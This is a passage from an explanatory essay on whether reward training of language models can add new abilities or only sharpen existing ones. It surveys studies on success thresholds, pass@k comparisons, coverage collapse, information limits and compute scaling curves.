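|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,726 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 797 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.8 |

If the curve from the puzzle world applied, the run would have about a 90% chance of taking off if the base model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, and a 0.2% chance if it succeeded once in a million. At the lower rate, a 50% chance would require about 4.4 million groups, or 35 million attempts, more than six times as many as in all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

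There is no reason to expect the number 35 to hold elsewhere. The count remained the best predictor in all 13 variations of the training recipe the team tried, but the number of successful groups a run needed changed. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled it, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The fitted curve also failed to predict results for recipes outside the range it came from. The world is also simple, with a vocabulary of 108 words and one skill shared by all its puzzles. The team wanted to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, but could not train it with rewards because it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly due to invalid commands.

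The count is also harder to apply to a large model. In the puzzle world, the team could calculate tiny success rates from the model's probabilities, but with long free-form answers a developer usually has to estimate them by sampling. If the planned run would contain 35 successes, a sample one tenth its size would contain only three or four, so the estimate would be rough just where the outcome is most uncertain.

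### Learning a task with no initial successes

A pretrained model seems to contradict the rule at first. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced DELTA in *RL Grokking Recipe*. It is a set of programming problems that includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a browser game from 2010. The player builds a factory that reads coloured tapes carried by robots and accepts or rejects each robot. They invented a text language for these factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in it during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tapes contain a given sequence of colours.

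The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Reward training that gave a point only when a program passed every test did not improve the model, as expected, since the update is zero when every attempt scores zero. After a different training schedule, the model solved nearly all the puzzles.

The new schedule had two stages. In the first, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Programs in the same group now got different scores even though none was fully correct, so training could favour the better ones. With this reward alone, progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every test. One likely reason is that a crude program can earn partial credit. For example, a factory that accepts every tape passes every test in which the right response is to accept.

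After this warm-up, the team switched the model back to the strict reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The model may still have been learning during the plateau. Each step had 48 problems with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps contained 345,600 attempts. A success rate of 0.1%, too low to see on most graphs, would have produced about 350 successes.

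In this experiment, a model learned a task on which it had no measured success, but only after a warm-up that rewarded something else produced its first successes. A sample with no successes also doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If a model fails all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, or 12,800 attempts in total, its average success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,300 at the 95% confidence level.

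Easier problems could replace the warm-up, provided they trained the right skill. Models that first practised recognising other colour patterns went on to master the target puzzles, but models that practised treating the tapes as binary numbers did not, although the two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally hard. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little with partial credit and then stalled, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warm-up depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the task.

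### When the missing piece is a formula

In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge that a model rarely uses in scientific calculation. They tested whether models notice when a familiar formula stops being valid. For example, when carbon dioxide increases slightly, the extra heating of the Earth is roughly proportional to the increase. If the concentration doubles from 280 parts per million, this linear formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, but the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

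The team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on 70 such cases, which they call mechanisms. Before training, they sampled 1,280 attempts per mechanism from each model, 64 at each of 20 problems. Qwen3-8B never found a correct answer for 14 mechanisms, and Qwen3.5-9B never found one for 5. Reward training raised accuracy on new versions of the problems to at least 50% for only 3 of these 19 model-mechanism pairs.

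For each mechanism, the share of problems that the base model solved at least once in 64 attempts predicted very well whether reward training would fix it. In a random pair of one mechanism that training fixed and one that it didn't, the fixed one had the higher share about 91% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, training succeeded on 6 of 32 mechanisms where fewer than 0.5% of the base model's attempts were correct, and on all 10 where more than 10% were. Even the rare correct answers overstated the model's ability, because about half of the programs that produced them were right by coincidence and gave wrong answers when the team reran them with different numbers.

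In the one case where the team tried more training, they continued a run of Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on eight mechanisms it had not learned, and it still learned none of them. For seven of the eight, none of the roughly 8,500 attempts per mechanism earned a reward, so the gradient for those problems stayed at zero.

This limit looks harder than the one in the puzzle world, where more budget was enough, but 8,500 attempts per mechanism are too few to be sure. If one attempt in 10,000 were correct, the extra training would be expected to contain fewer than one success per mechanism. So the model might never produce the formula, or it might produce it too rarely for this budget. The tasks also differ in that every successful switch in the puzzle world taught the same general skill, while finding the formula for methane does little to help the model find the one for evaporating raindrops. A developer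 who applies the count should therefore include only problems that share the missing skill.

A little supervised fine-tuning before reward training raised the accuracy that reward training reached by 33.1 percentage points (95% interval 20.7 to 46.4). The team gave the base model the correct formula, let it write programs that used the formula, and kept the programs that worked. They then removed the formula from the question and fine-tuned the model to produce the same programs.

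To test whether the formulas in the examples caused the gain, the team ran an experiment with Qwen3-8B on 17 mechanisms that reward training had failed to fix. In each of two runs, they randomly assigned each mechanism 0, 1, 2 or 4 worked examples. Mechanisms with examples ended 61.3 points (38.5 to 82.9) more accurate than those without. Across both runs, the model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 cases with examples and in none of the 8 without.

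| Worked examples | Accuracy after the warm-up | Accuracy after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 87.5% |

After a warm-up on a single example, the model still failed nearly every time, but its average success rate of 3.3% was enough for training on rewards to produce most of the remaining improvement. At that rate, about 24% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. A repeat on another model, Ministral 3 8B, found a 50-point difference in the same direction, but the interval ran from −20 to 94, which did not meet the standard the team had set in advance.

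Ran and colleagues also tried training with feedback on every token. The teacher was a frozen copy of the base model with the correct formula in its prompt. Training pulled the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, without the formula in the student's prompt. On seven mechanisms that the base model had never solved, accuracy rose from 0 to 70.7% (40.0 to 95.4). It stayed at 0 when the teacher was given no formula or the wrong one. This agrees with the theory that step-by-step feedback can get past the base-model barrier, but here the feedback came from a teacher that had been given the correct formula.

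These methods make premise 3 much easier to satisfy for tasks that people already know how to solve. They help less with superhuman solutions, because the formulas came from textbooks and scientific papers, and people can't write a worked example of a method they haven't discovered.

### What kind of threshold this is

The evidence favours a threshold that depends on the task, the training budget and the recipe. If successes are rare and $M$ is the number of groups that call for a skill, the expected number of successful groups is roughly $MGp$. When a recipe needs $D^*$ successful groups for even odds of take-off, the base model's success rate has to be about

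$$p^* \approx \frac{D^*}{M G}$$

If training needs 35 successes, as in the puzzle world, and uses 100,000 groups of 8 attempts, the threshold is about 1 in 23,000. Ten times as many groups would lower it to 1 in 230,000. A recipe that needed three times as many successes would raise it to about 1 in 7,600. The threshold is gradual, because chance affects which runs near it start to improve.

The training method can change which ability matters. In the physics study, the student's own success rate predicted what ordinary reward training would fix, while the teacher's accuracy with the formula predicted what training with token-by-token feedback would fix. Neither measure predicted the other method's results. A model may therefore be below the threshold for one method and above it for another.

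General capability matters indirectly, because more capable models tend to succeed at more tasks. Qwen3.5-9B failed completely on fewer physical mechanisms than Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3.5-27B still never solved five of them, including three that the 9B model had also failed to solve. In the puzzle world, models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters showed no detectable difference in the number of successful groups they needed. These are small models on narrow tests, so the results can't rule out that much larger models learn from fewer successes. But they are a reason to measure success on the task itself before drawing conclusions from a model's size or its scores elsewhere.

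Reinforcement learning can also start from small improvements that the base model sometimes makes, even if it almost never produces a superhuman answer. Suppose an answer has to improve by four levels to beat the best person, and the model has a 1% chance of making each improvement. Its chance of making all four in one attempt is 1 in 100 million. If only the final level earns reward, collecting 35 successes takes about 3.5 billion attempts. If every level earns reward, and the model learns each one before moving on, collecting 35 successes at each level takes about 14,000 attempts in total.

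Tasks differ in whether they offer intermediate levels of success between what the model can already do and the target. Speeding up a program does, since every small gain in speed raises the score. A proof checker can only pass or fail an attempted proof of an unsolved conjecture, so the intermediate levels have to come from easier theorems. The DELTA experiments show that one set of practice problems can lead to the target while another, equally difficult set does not.

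## Whether training adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Reward training acts on answers that the model already gives occasionally. The main objection to the argument is therefore that training may teach the model nothing new and only make it give its best existing answers more often, which researchers call sharpening. If sharpening is all that happens, the base model, which learned mostly from human text, limits what the trained model can do.

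### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if RLVR adds abilities, a trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts. They therefore compared pass@k before and after training, for k up to 1,024. The base models were mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

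The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

The team also ran its own training, which shows the change over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

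| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

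Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \pi_0(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives the whole answer, and the power $-1/T$ averages this over the answer's $T$ tokens. The base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as it predicted the more typical of its own. This is the weakest part of the case, because it covers only two problems and an average over tokens can hide one very unlikely step. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 1.20. If one of those tokens instead had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise only to 1.22, but the base model would almost never write that answer.

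By contrast, distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers, raised the whole pass@k curve of a 7-billion-parameter model, including at large k. So a model of that size can learn to reason better than it did after reward training.

The crossing is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Three of the six training algorithms it compares finished with a slightly higher pass@256 on new problems than the base model (69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7%, against 69.1%). These differences are tiny, and a fairer reading is that moderate training left pass@256 roughly unchanged and longer training lowered it. In their NeurIPS slides, Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community, and add that a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a more capable model, showed the same pattern.

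### What many attempts can show

The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross even when the trained model is far more useful. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of its attempts. After training, it always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. The trained model scores 70% however many attempts it gets, while the base model scores 2% with one attempt, just over 70% with 60, and 99.4% with 256. The trained model no longer tries approaches that sometimes worked on the other 30 problems, but nearly everyone would still choose it.

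A crossing also does not prove that the trained model learned nothing. If training had taught it to solve five problems that the base model never could, the base model would still lead by more than 20 points at 256 attempts, and only a problem-by-problem comparison would reveal the five.

A higher pass@256 after training is ambiguous too. If the success rate on a problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, its pass@256 rises from 23% to 92%. A researcher who counts solved problems would probably record a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. In principle, a base model gives every possible text some probability, so it would solve every problem given an astronomically large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this but note that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts.

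Lucky guesses can also produce correct answers. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems, or about 19 out of 30. Guessing favours the base model, because a trained model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions by hand. On AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could occasionally guess their answers without reasoning. Of the remaining 18, the base model solved seven in fewer than 5% of its attempts. One of these was too unclear to judge, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but the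 AIME check left out the problems where guessing matters most.

### Counting only valid reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. They used another language model, with 8 billion parameters, to check each solution several times.

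The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised them. The difference was smaller on easier benchmarks, because the base model could solve most of their problems properly given enough attempts. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva. The team attributes this to the training problems, which all had whole-number answers, while many Minerva problems are about physics and have free-form answers.

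The result depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues read some of the solutions the judge rejected and agreed with the rejections, but that check doesn't measure how often it accepted flawed ones. The judge may also have graded the trained model's solutions more leniently if they were tidier.

Their programming results avoid this problem because tests determine whether each program is correct. AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the model it started from on most of six versions of a programming benchmark, even at large k. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also kept a lead, which came entirely from the medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues tested other models on similar benchmarks and found that the original model overtook the trained one at large k, so the outcome seems to depend on how developers train the model and how hard the benchmark is.

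Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding only the final answer improves the reasoning on average, provided that valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. If valid reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 5%, then in a group of attempts that contains both, the valid ones usually score above the group's average and become more probable. This effect ends when every attempt gives the right answer. On a typical problem that reached this point in their training run, about 30% of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

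### Longer training and longer answers

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for longer, and its title claims that this expands what models can solve. Wen and colleagues describe its findings as mixed, with new patterns of reasoning but also some acknowledged loss in pass@k. *ProRL* suggests that earlier projects trained on a single subject and ended before the model began to explore. More steps alone probably don't expand what models can solve, since pass@256 in the table above fell as training went on. If *ProRL* is right, the range of problems or some other part of the method must matter as well.

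Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, try to explain when each side is right. They think sharpening explains most of the gain when developers limit answers to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, train on a narrow set of problems and reward only the final result. The training run in the table closely matches these conditions, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, one collection of mathematics problems and a reward of 0 or 1.

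With room for longer answers, a model can learn to chain skills it already has. Many models are better at checking a solution than at producing one. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of tries and always notices when it has failed. If it learns to try up to five times within one answer, it will succeed 83% of the time. The base model might almost never write such a long sequence, even though it can do every part. The trained model therefore solves problems that the base model in practice does not, though whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

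Setlur and Kumar also report an experiment on problems that a fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Training with a reward for the final answer rarely made these problems solvable, but training with process rewards enabled the model to solve many of them.

### Learning to combine skills

It is hard to tell from ordinary benchmarks whether reinforcement learning added an ability, because nobody knows exactly what the base model learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented a task that no model could have seen. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts marks around each letter, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". The model has to work out the result of applying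 functions one after another, and the order matters. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", but the reverse order gives "«a»«a»«b»".

The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function given only its name. The team then trained the model with GRPO on problems that combined two functions, rewarding correct results and providing no worked examples. Finally, they tested the model on combinations of up to eight functions, using only functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

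Reward training on pairs of functions raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Reward training on single functions did almost nothing for these longer combinations, so the training problems had to involve combining functions. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs was also much less effective. It reached 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on combinations of three, compared with 64% and 27% for reward training.

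In the pass@k curves for single functions and pairs, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts grew, as expected if training only sharpens existing abilities. On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies saw only sharpening partly because they used problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts. Averaging results over easy and hard problems can hide a gain on the hard ones.

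The model's mistakes also changed. Before training on pairs, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to problems with three functions. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reward training on string combinations, with no further practice on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but without the basics of Countdown failed completely.

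This is the clearest evidence that reward training can produce abilities the base model could not reach in practice. But the functions are artificial, and the team made sure the model knew all of them beforehand. Real problems rarely divide so neatly into parts a model has already mastered.

### A curriculum with a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) aimed training at problems just beyond the base model's reach. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then continued GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough that the model could sometimes solve.

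The team tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks. The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but results varied widely, with pass@256 rising in seven of the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, falling in six and staying the same in two. Counted across all five models, those trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had not, but no longer solved about 38 that the base models had.

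The study does not show that rewards did this. The teacher supplied at most 103 solutions per model over the three rounds, but even one worked example could make a large difference in the physics experiments described earlier. Cai and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, or the same curriculum without a teacher, so their results cannot separate the effect of the solutions from that of the curriculum. They also scored only final answers, so some correct answers may have been guesses.

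Some of the starting scores look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt and only 15% of MATH500, a much easier set. A test setting, such as a limit that cut its answers short, may have lowered its scores. If so, part of the gain for such a model could come from learning to finish its answers within the limit.

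A gain that depends on a teacher is also less useful for surpassing people, because the teacher must already be able to solve problems at the edge of the student's ability. The DELTA experiments are better evidence here because the model overcame its lack of successes with partial credit and no worked solutions.

### Whether superhuman performance needs new abilities

The definition of narrow superhuman performance compares average scores, regardless of whether the base model could already give the winning answers. Sharpening alone might therefore be enough to meet it.

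A base model might solve each problem in a set on 2% of its attempts, while the best human expert solves them half the time. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the model would solve 99.4% of them (its pass@256). If reward training raised its single-attempt success rate to 90%, it would beat the expert by a wide margin, even if the base model could already have produced every answer it gave.

Training seems to have plenty of room to improve scores by concentrating existing abilities. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 69.1% of the new competition problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the best of the six algorithms raised the success rate on single attempts to only 28.1%. A model that reliably solved all the problems the base model solved at least once would more than double that score, though some of the 69.1% comes from lucky guesses.

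Sharpening has a much larger effect on long tasks. Suppose a model must get 50 steps right to complete a task, and it gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and the model cannot correct them, it completes the task with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% gives $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. An expert who makes a mistake on 2% of steps would complete the task about 36% of the time. Sharpening would therefore take the model from far below the expert to well above, even though the model could already do every step before training.

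On a 200-step task, the same change looks like an entirely new ability. The base model would succeed about 0.7 times in a billion attempts, so its pass@256 would be practically zero. The improved model would succeed on 13% of attempts. Whether training has sharpened the model or added an ability therefore depends on whether one measures individual steps or the whole task.

Training on the 200-step task alone could not have produced this improvement, because the base model would almost never have earned a reward. But it completes a 10-step task 35% of the time, which gives training plenty of successes to reinforce. If the reliability it gains there carries over to longer tasks, as the skill of combining functions did, short tasks can prepare a model for long ones that it has never completed.

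### How high the ceiling is

Sceptics can accept this arithmetic and still doubt the conclusion. If training only makes existing successes more reliable, its gains stop once the model reliably performs every step the base model could already do. The trained model may then be far better than the base model but still not especially good by human standards. The conclusion follows only if this ceiling is above the best person's performance, and greater reliability alone does not guarantee that.

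On the competition problems, perfect sharpening would bring the model to about 69%, which would be superhuman if the best person scored 60% but not if the best person scored 80%. On long tasks, a single step that the model almost never gets right is enough to keep the ceiling low. A model that gets each of the first 49 steps right 99% of the time, but finds the idea needed for the last one only once in a billion tries, will complete the task about six times in 10 billion.

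The ceiling is not completely fixed, because each round of training changes what the model samples in the next. An answer that was too rare to find at the start may become common enough to find after the model has learned something simpler. This happened in the experiment with string functions, where the model knew the parts and the training problems rewarded combining them. Training failed on Countdown when the model lacked the basics.

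The objection is therefore weaker for tasks that people fail mainly because of slips, fatigue or lack of time, such as a long calculation made up of routine steps. It still mostly holds for problems that need an idea no one has written down. It is hard to know in advance which of these difficulties applies to an unsolved problem, because the model's first few hundred attempts may all fail in either case.

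## What the training costs and how far the gains carry

Even if a base model sometimes gives a better answer than any person, training still has to make that answer common before the budget runs out (premise 4), and the improvement has to hold on new problems of the same kind (premise 5). Either premise can fail when the reward is perfect.

### When the reward rises and the best answer disappears

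*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy's average reward can rise at every step without the policy giving the best answer more often. The proof is for the plain policy gradient and assumes that the trainer knows the gradient exactly, so the result does not depend on sampling error.

Their small example has one prompt and 102 possible answers. The best answer earns a reward of 1, a runner-up earns 0.8, and the other 100 earn nothing. The base model gives the best answer 1/16 of the time and the runner-up 1/3 of the time. Each answer $i$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_i$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Ignoring the KL penalty, which has no effect on the first step, one step of training changes these numbers by

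$$\Delta\theta_i = \alpha\, \pi(i)\,\big[r(i) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\bar r$ is the current average reward, 0.329 at the start. The answer's own probability multiplies its advantage, so common answers get bigger pushes. The best answer's number rises by 0.0625 × 0.671, or 0.042, and the runner-up's by 0.333 × 0.471, or 0.157. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward is up to 0.356 and the runner-up's probability is up to 36.9%, but the probability of the best answer has slipped from 6.25% to 6.16%.

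This continues until the runner-up has nearly all the probability and the average reward is stuck near 0.8. The best answer still has a positive advantage, but it is now so rare that it has little effect on training. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse, since coverage measures how readily the model produces a best-scoring answer. With a weak KL penalty towards the base model, the average reward took 7,364 steps to reach 0.99.

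The theorem uses a similar problem in which the wait can be far longer. The best answer earns 1, the runner-up earns $1 - 3\varepsilon$, and the base model gives the best answer one time in six. Before the average reward can settle within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the policy has to pass through a stage at which the best answer takes at least $e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}/7$ attempts on average to appear. The number of training steps is at least

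$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and a learning rate of 0.2, the highest the theorem allows, the probability of the best answer falls from one in six per attempt to less than one in 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Without a KL penalty, training takes more than $10^{25}$ steps for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, according to a separate bound. Best-of-$n$ sampling from the base model would find the best answer in about six attempts.

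In the 57-billion-step case, though, the second-best answer has a reward of 0.9997, so a developer who gave up would lose only 0.0003 in reward. In the small example, where the gap was 0.2, training was slow but finished. Coverage collapse is therefore worst when the best answer is only slightly better than a much more common one. This could happen when a model that already knows the method behind a human record is trained to beat that record by a small margin.

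It also requires a graded reward. If answers to a single problem only pass or fail, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. With many problems, success on some could still fall as the average rises, because training on one problem changes the parameters used for all. The drop in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues saw during long training may be an example, but the theorem covers only a single prompt with a separate parameter for each answer.

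### Moving the reference policy

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. If it is strong, the policy cannot move far enough to do well, and if it is weak, it starts to pull back only after the best answer has become very rare. The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is a strong penalty towards a reference that moves. The trainer improves the policy a little, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. If each round reaches its target, the policy after $t$ rounds is

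$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $1/\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best answer now gains on every other answer in every round, however rare it is. The average reward is within $(\log C)/(\eta t)$ of the maximum, where $C$ is the base model's coverage coefficient.

In the small example, $\eta$ was about 0.78. With that value, the formula predicts that the average reward will pass 0.99 in the 30th round. The actual run, with 100 steps per round, passed 0.99 at step 2,911, also in the 30th round. Resetting every 10 steps reduced this to 520 steps.

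The bound depends on $C$ only through its logarithm, so a base model with a coverage coefficient of a million needs only about five times as many rounds as one with a coefficient of 16. But in the versions of the method that learn from samples, the guaranteed number of attempts grows at least in proportion to $C$, so resets do not help much with answers that the base model almost never gives.

The evidence consists of proofs and the 102-answer example, so it doesn't show how often coverage collapse happens in real language models. The full guarantees assume that the model's internal features stay fixed and that each answer is a single unit, not a sequence of tokens. Some developers, including DeepSeek, already reset the reference, while others use no penalty and still get large gains. The theorem shows that good coverage at the start does not guarantee that premise 4 holds, but the failure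 it describes has a known remedy.

### How much one score can teach

Even when the updates point the right way, each attempt may tell the trainer very little. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, the average information in a score is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives the trainer one bit of information on average when half the attempts succeed. At a success rate of 1%, it gives only 0.081 bits, because the trainer could nearly always have guessed the result, so learning one bit takes about 12 attempts. At one success in 10,000, it takes about 680.

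Each attempt supplied at most one bit, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.67 megabytes, less than many photographs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training took 100,000 graphics-processor hours (GPU-hours), or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. That is about 68 GPU-seconds per attempt, and at least that many per bit.

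Long tasks make this worse because the model has to write more before it gets a score and usually succeeds less often. A task that takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds half the time yields one bit per 1,000 tokens. A task 100 times as long with a 1% success rate yields 0.081 bits per 100,000 tokens, or about 1,240 times less per token. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued from this kind of arithmetic that reinforcement learning uses computing power very inefficiently, and becomes less efficient as developers move to longer tasks.

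The arithmetic is right, but there are good reasons to doubt that it sets a low limit on performance. Some bits are more useful than others, since much of the information in ordinary text concerns wording, while a score concerns only whether the answer was right. A few bits can also change behaviour a great deal if the model already has the skills, because choosing among a million known strategies takes only 20 bits. This argument is strongest when training sharpens existing skills. If the model doesn't already know a superhuman method, training has to build one, which may take far more information.

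AlphaZero is a better counterexample because it started from random play. Each of its 44 million chess games had three possible results, so the results provided at most 1.58 bits per game, or about 9 megabytes in total. It could learn so much from so little because its search used computing power to produce a training target for every move. Language model developers can also get more information from each attempt by scoring its steps, using graded scores, or choosing problems that the model solves about half the time. The information limit therefore mainly raises the cost of training on long tasks that the model rarely completes and that give a single score at the end.

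Developers appear willing to pay for reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, an executive at Scale AI, which sells training data and environments, told Kantrowitz (2026) that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. He also said that it needs much more computing than earlier kinds of training. Preparation adds to the cost, because trainers have to build a separate practice environment for each kind of task. An imitation banking website, for example, has to allow for almost every step a model might take.

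### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured what more computing buys. Over more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the success rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

In this formula, $C$ is the amount of computing (not the coverage coefficient), $R_0$ is the starting success rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. When $B$ is 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe, a run gets 80% of the total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90% at three times and 99% at ten times.

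The team used the curve to make forecasts. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000, and the later results closely followed the prediction. They also compared training choices by how these changed the fitted curve:

| Change | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
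| A newer formula for the updates (CISPO or GSPO) | Ceiling rises by a large margin |
| Room for longer answers (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each batch | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling, and it passes the smaller model with a sixth of the computing |
| Generating new attempts while the trainer is still updating | Mostly speed |
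| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little effect on the ceiling |

During training, one program generates the model's attempts and another computes the updates. Small rounding differences cause the two programs to calculate different probabilities for the same token. This can stop the model from improving for a reason unrelated to the task or to human ability.

The table makes the division between ceiling and speed look cleaner than it is. When the team started from their full recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings. A fix may matter a lot less in a robust recipe than in a fragile one. Ceilings also varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs of the same recipe.

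For premise 4, the ceiling matters more than the speed. In the team's comparison of methods, the best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. If the best person solved 70% of these problems, more compute would not take that run past the human level, although a larger model or longer answers might. Khatri and colleagues did not test people, so their results can't be used to compare the ceiling with human performance. The results show that a training run can have a ceiling even when its objective has none, and there is no reason for the run's ceiling to be at the human level.

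The ceiling is itself an estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flat part of the curve usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most projects can afford. Before then, a simpler law fits about equally well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

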